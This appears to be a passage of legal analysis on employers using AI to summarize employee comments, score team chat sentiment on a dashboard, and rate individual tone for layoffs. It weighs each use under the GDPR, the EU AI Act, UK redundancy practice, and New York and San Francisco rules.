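The quarterly summary of employee comments is the easiest to defend. Employees wrote the comments for the employer and could have left the comment box empty, and the employer can use the summary to answer a specific question about pay or workload. The GDPR applies in full if someone could identify the writers from their comments, which is likely in small groups even without names.

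A tool that summarizes comments is still being used to evaluate a worker if comments about one manager become a score in that manager's annual review, because the Commission counts feedback scores that go into employee files as a measure of performance. Comments can also create legal duties. If one describes sexual harassment, the employer has learned of it and may be liable for doing nothing, even if the software filed the comment under "team culture" and nobody read it. Someone should therefore check serious complaints individually.

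The live dashboard raises harder legal questions because, although it shows managers only an average, software reads everyone's messages all year to produce it. In the EU and the UK, the firm would have to explain why a survey isn't enough, which is difficult because the evidence that team chat scores predict anything is weak. In New York, a general notice of monitoring would probably satisfy the disclosure law, but the protection for employees who discuss their working conditions would still apply.

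Whether the dashboard is high-risk depends partly on how it calculates the score. Averaging each person's messages first gives a fairer picture of the team, but it also creates a score for every employee. Even if nobody looks at those scores, they make the tool look more like one that evaluates individuals. A firm should still use this method and plan to meet the high-risk duties. It should also delete the individual scores once it has the team average, and ban managers from using the dashboard in anyone's review, including the team manager's.

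Using an individual score in layoffs is the hardest of the three to defend legally. It could breach the GDPR even though the AI Act's text exclusion would probably keep it outside the ban and the high-risk duties won't start for another year. Under the GDPR, the firm would need to justify reading the messages, keep health and union data out of the score, and prove that managers make the decisions themselves. The score adds little beyond legal risk if managers decide on other evidence, and if they mostly follow it, the firm may be making the automated decisions that Article 22 restricts.

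British employment tribunals expect employers to choose people for redundancy by fair criteria that they can apply consistently, and the tone of someone's Slack messages would be hard to defend as such a criterion. In San Francisco, a firm that used tone this way would have to keep its records for four years and be ready to show how it tested for bias. New York's monitoring law would not prevent this use, but an employee who lost her job could challenge it in court, and the firm would need evidence that her tone score measured something relevant to the job.
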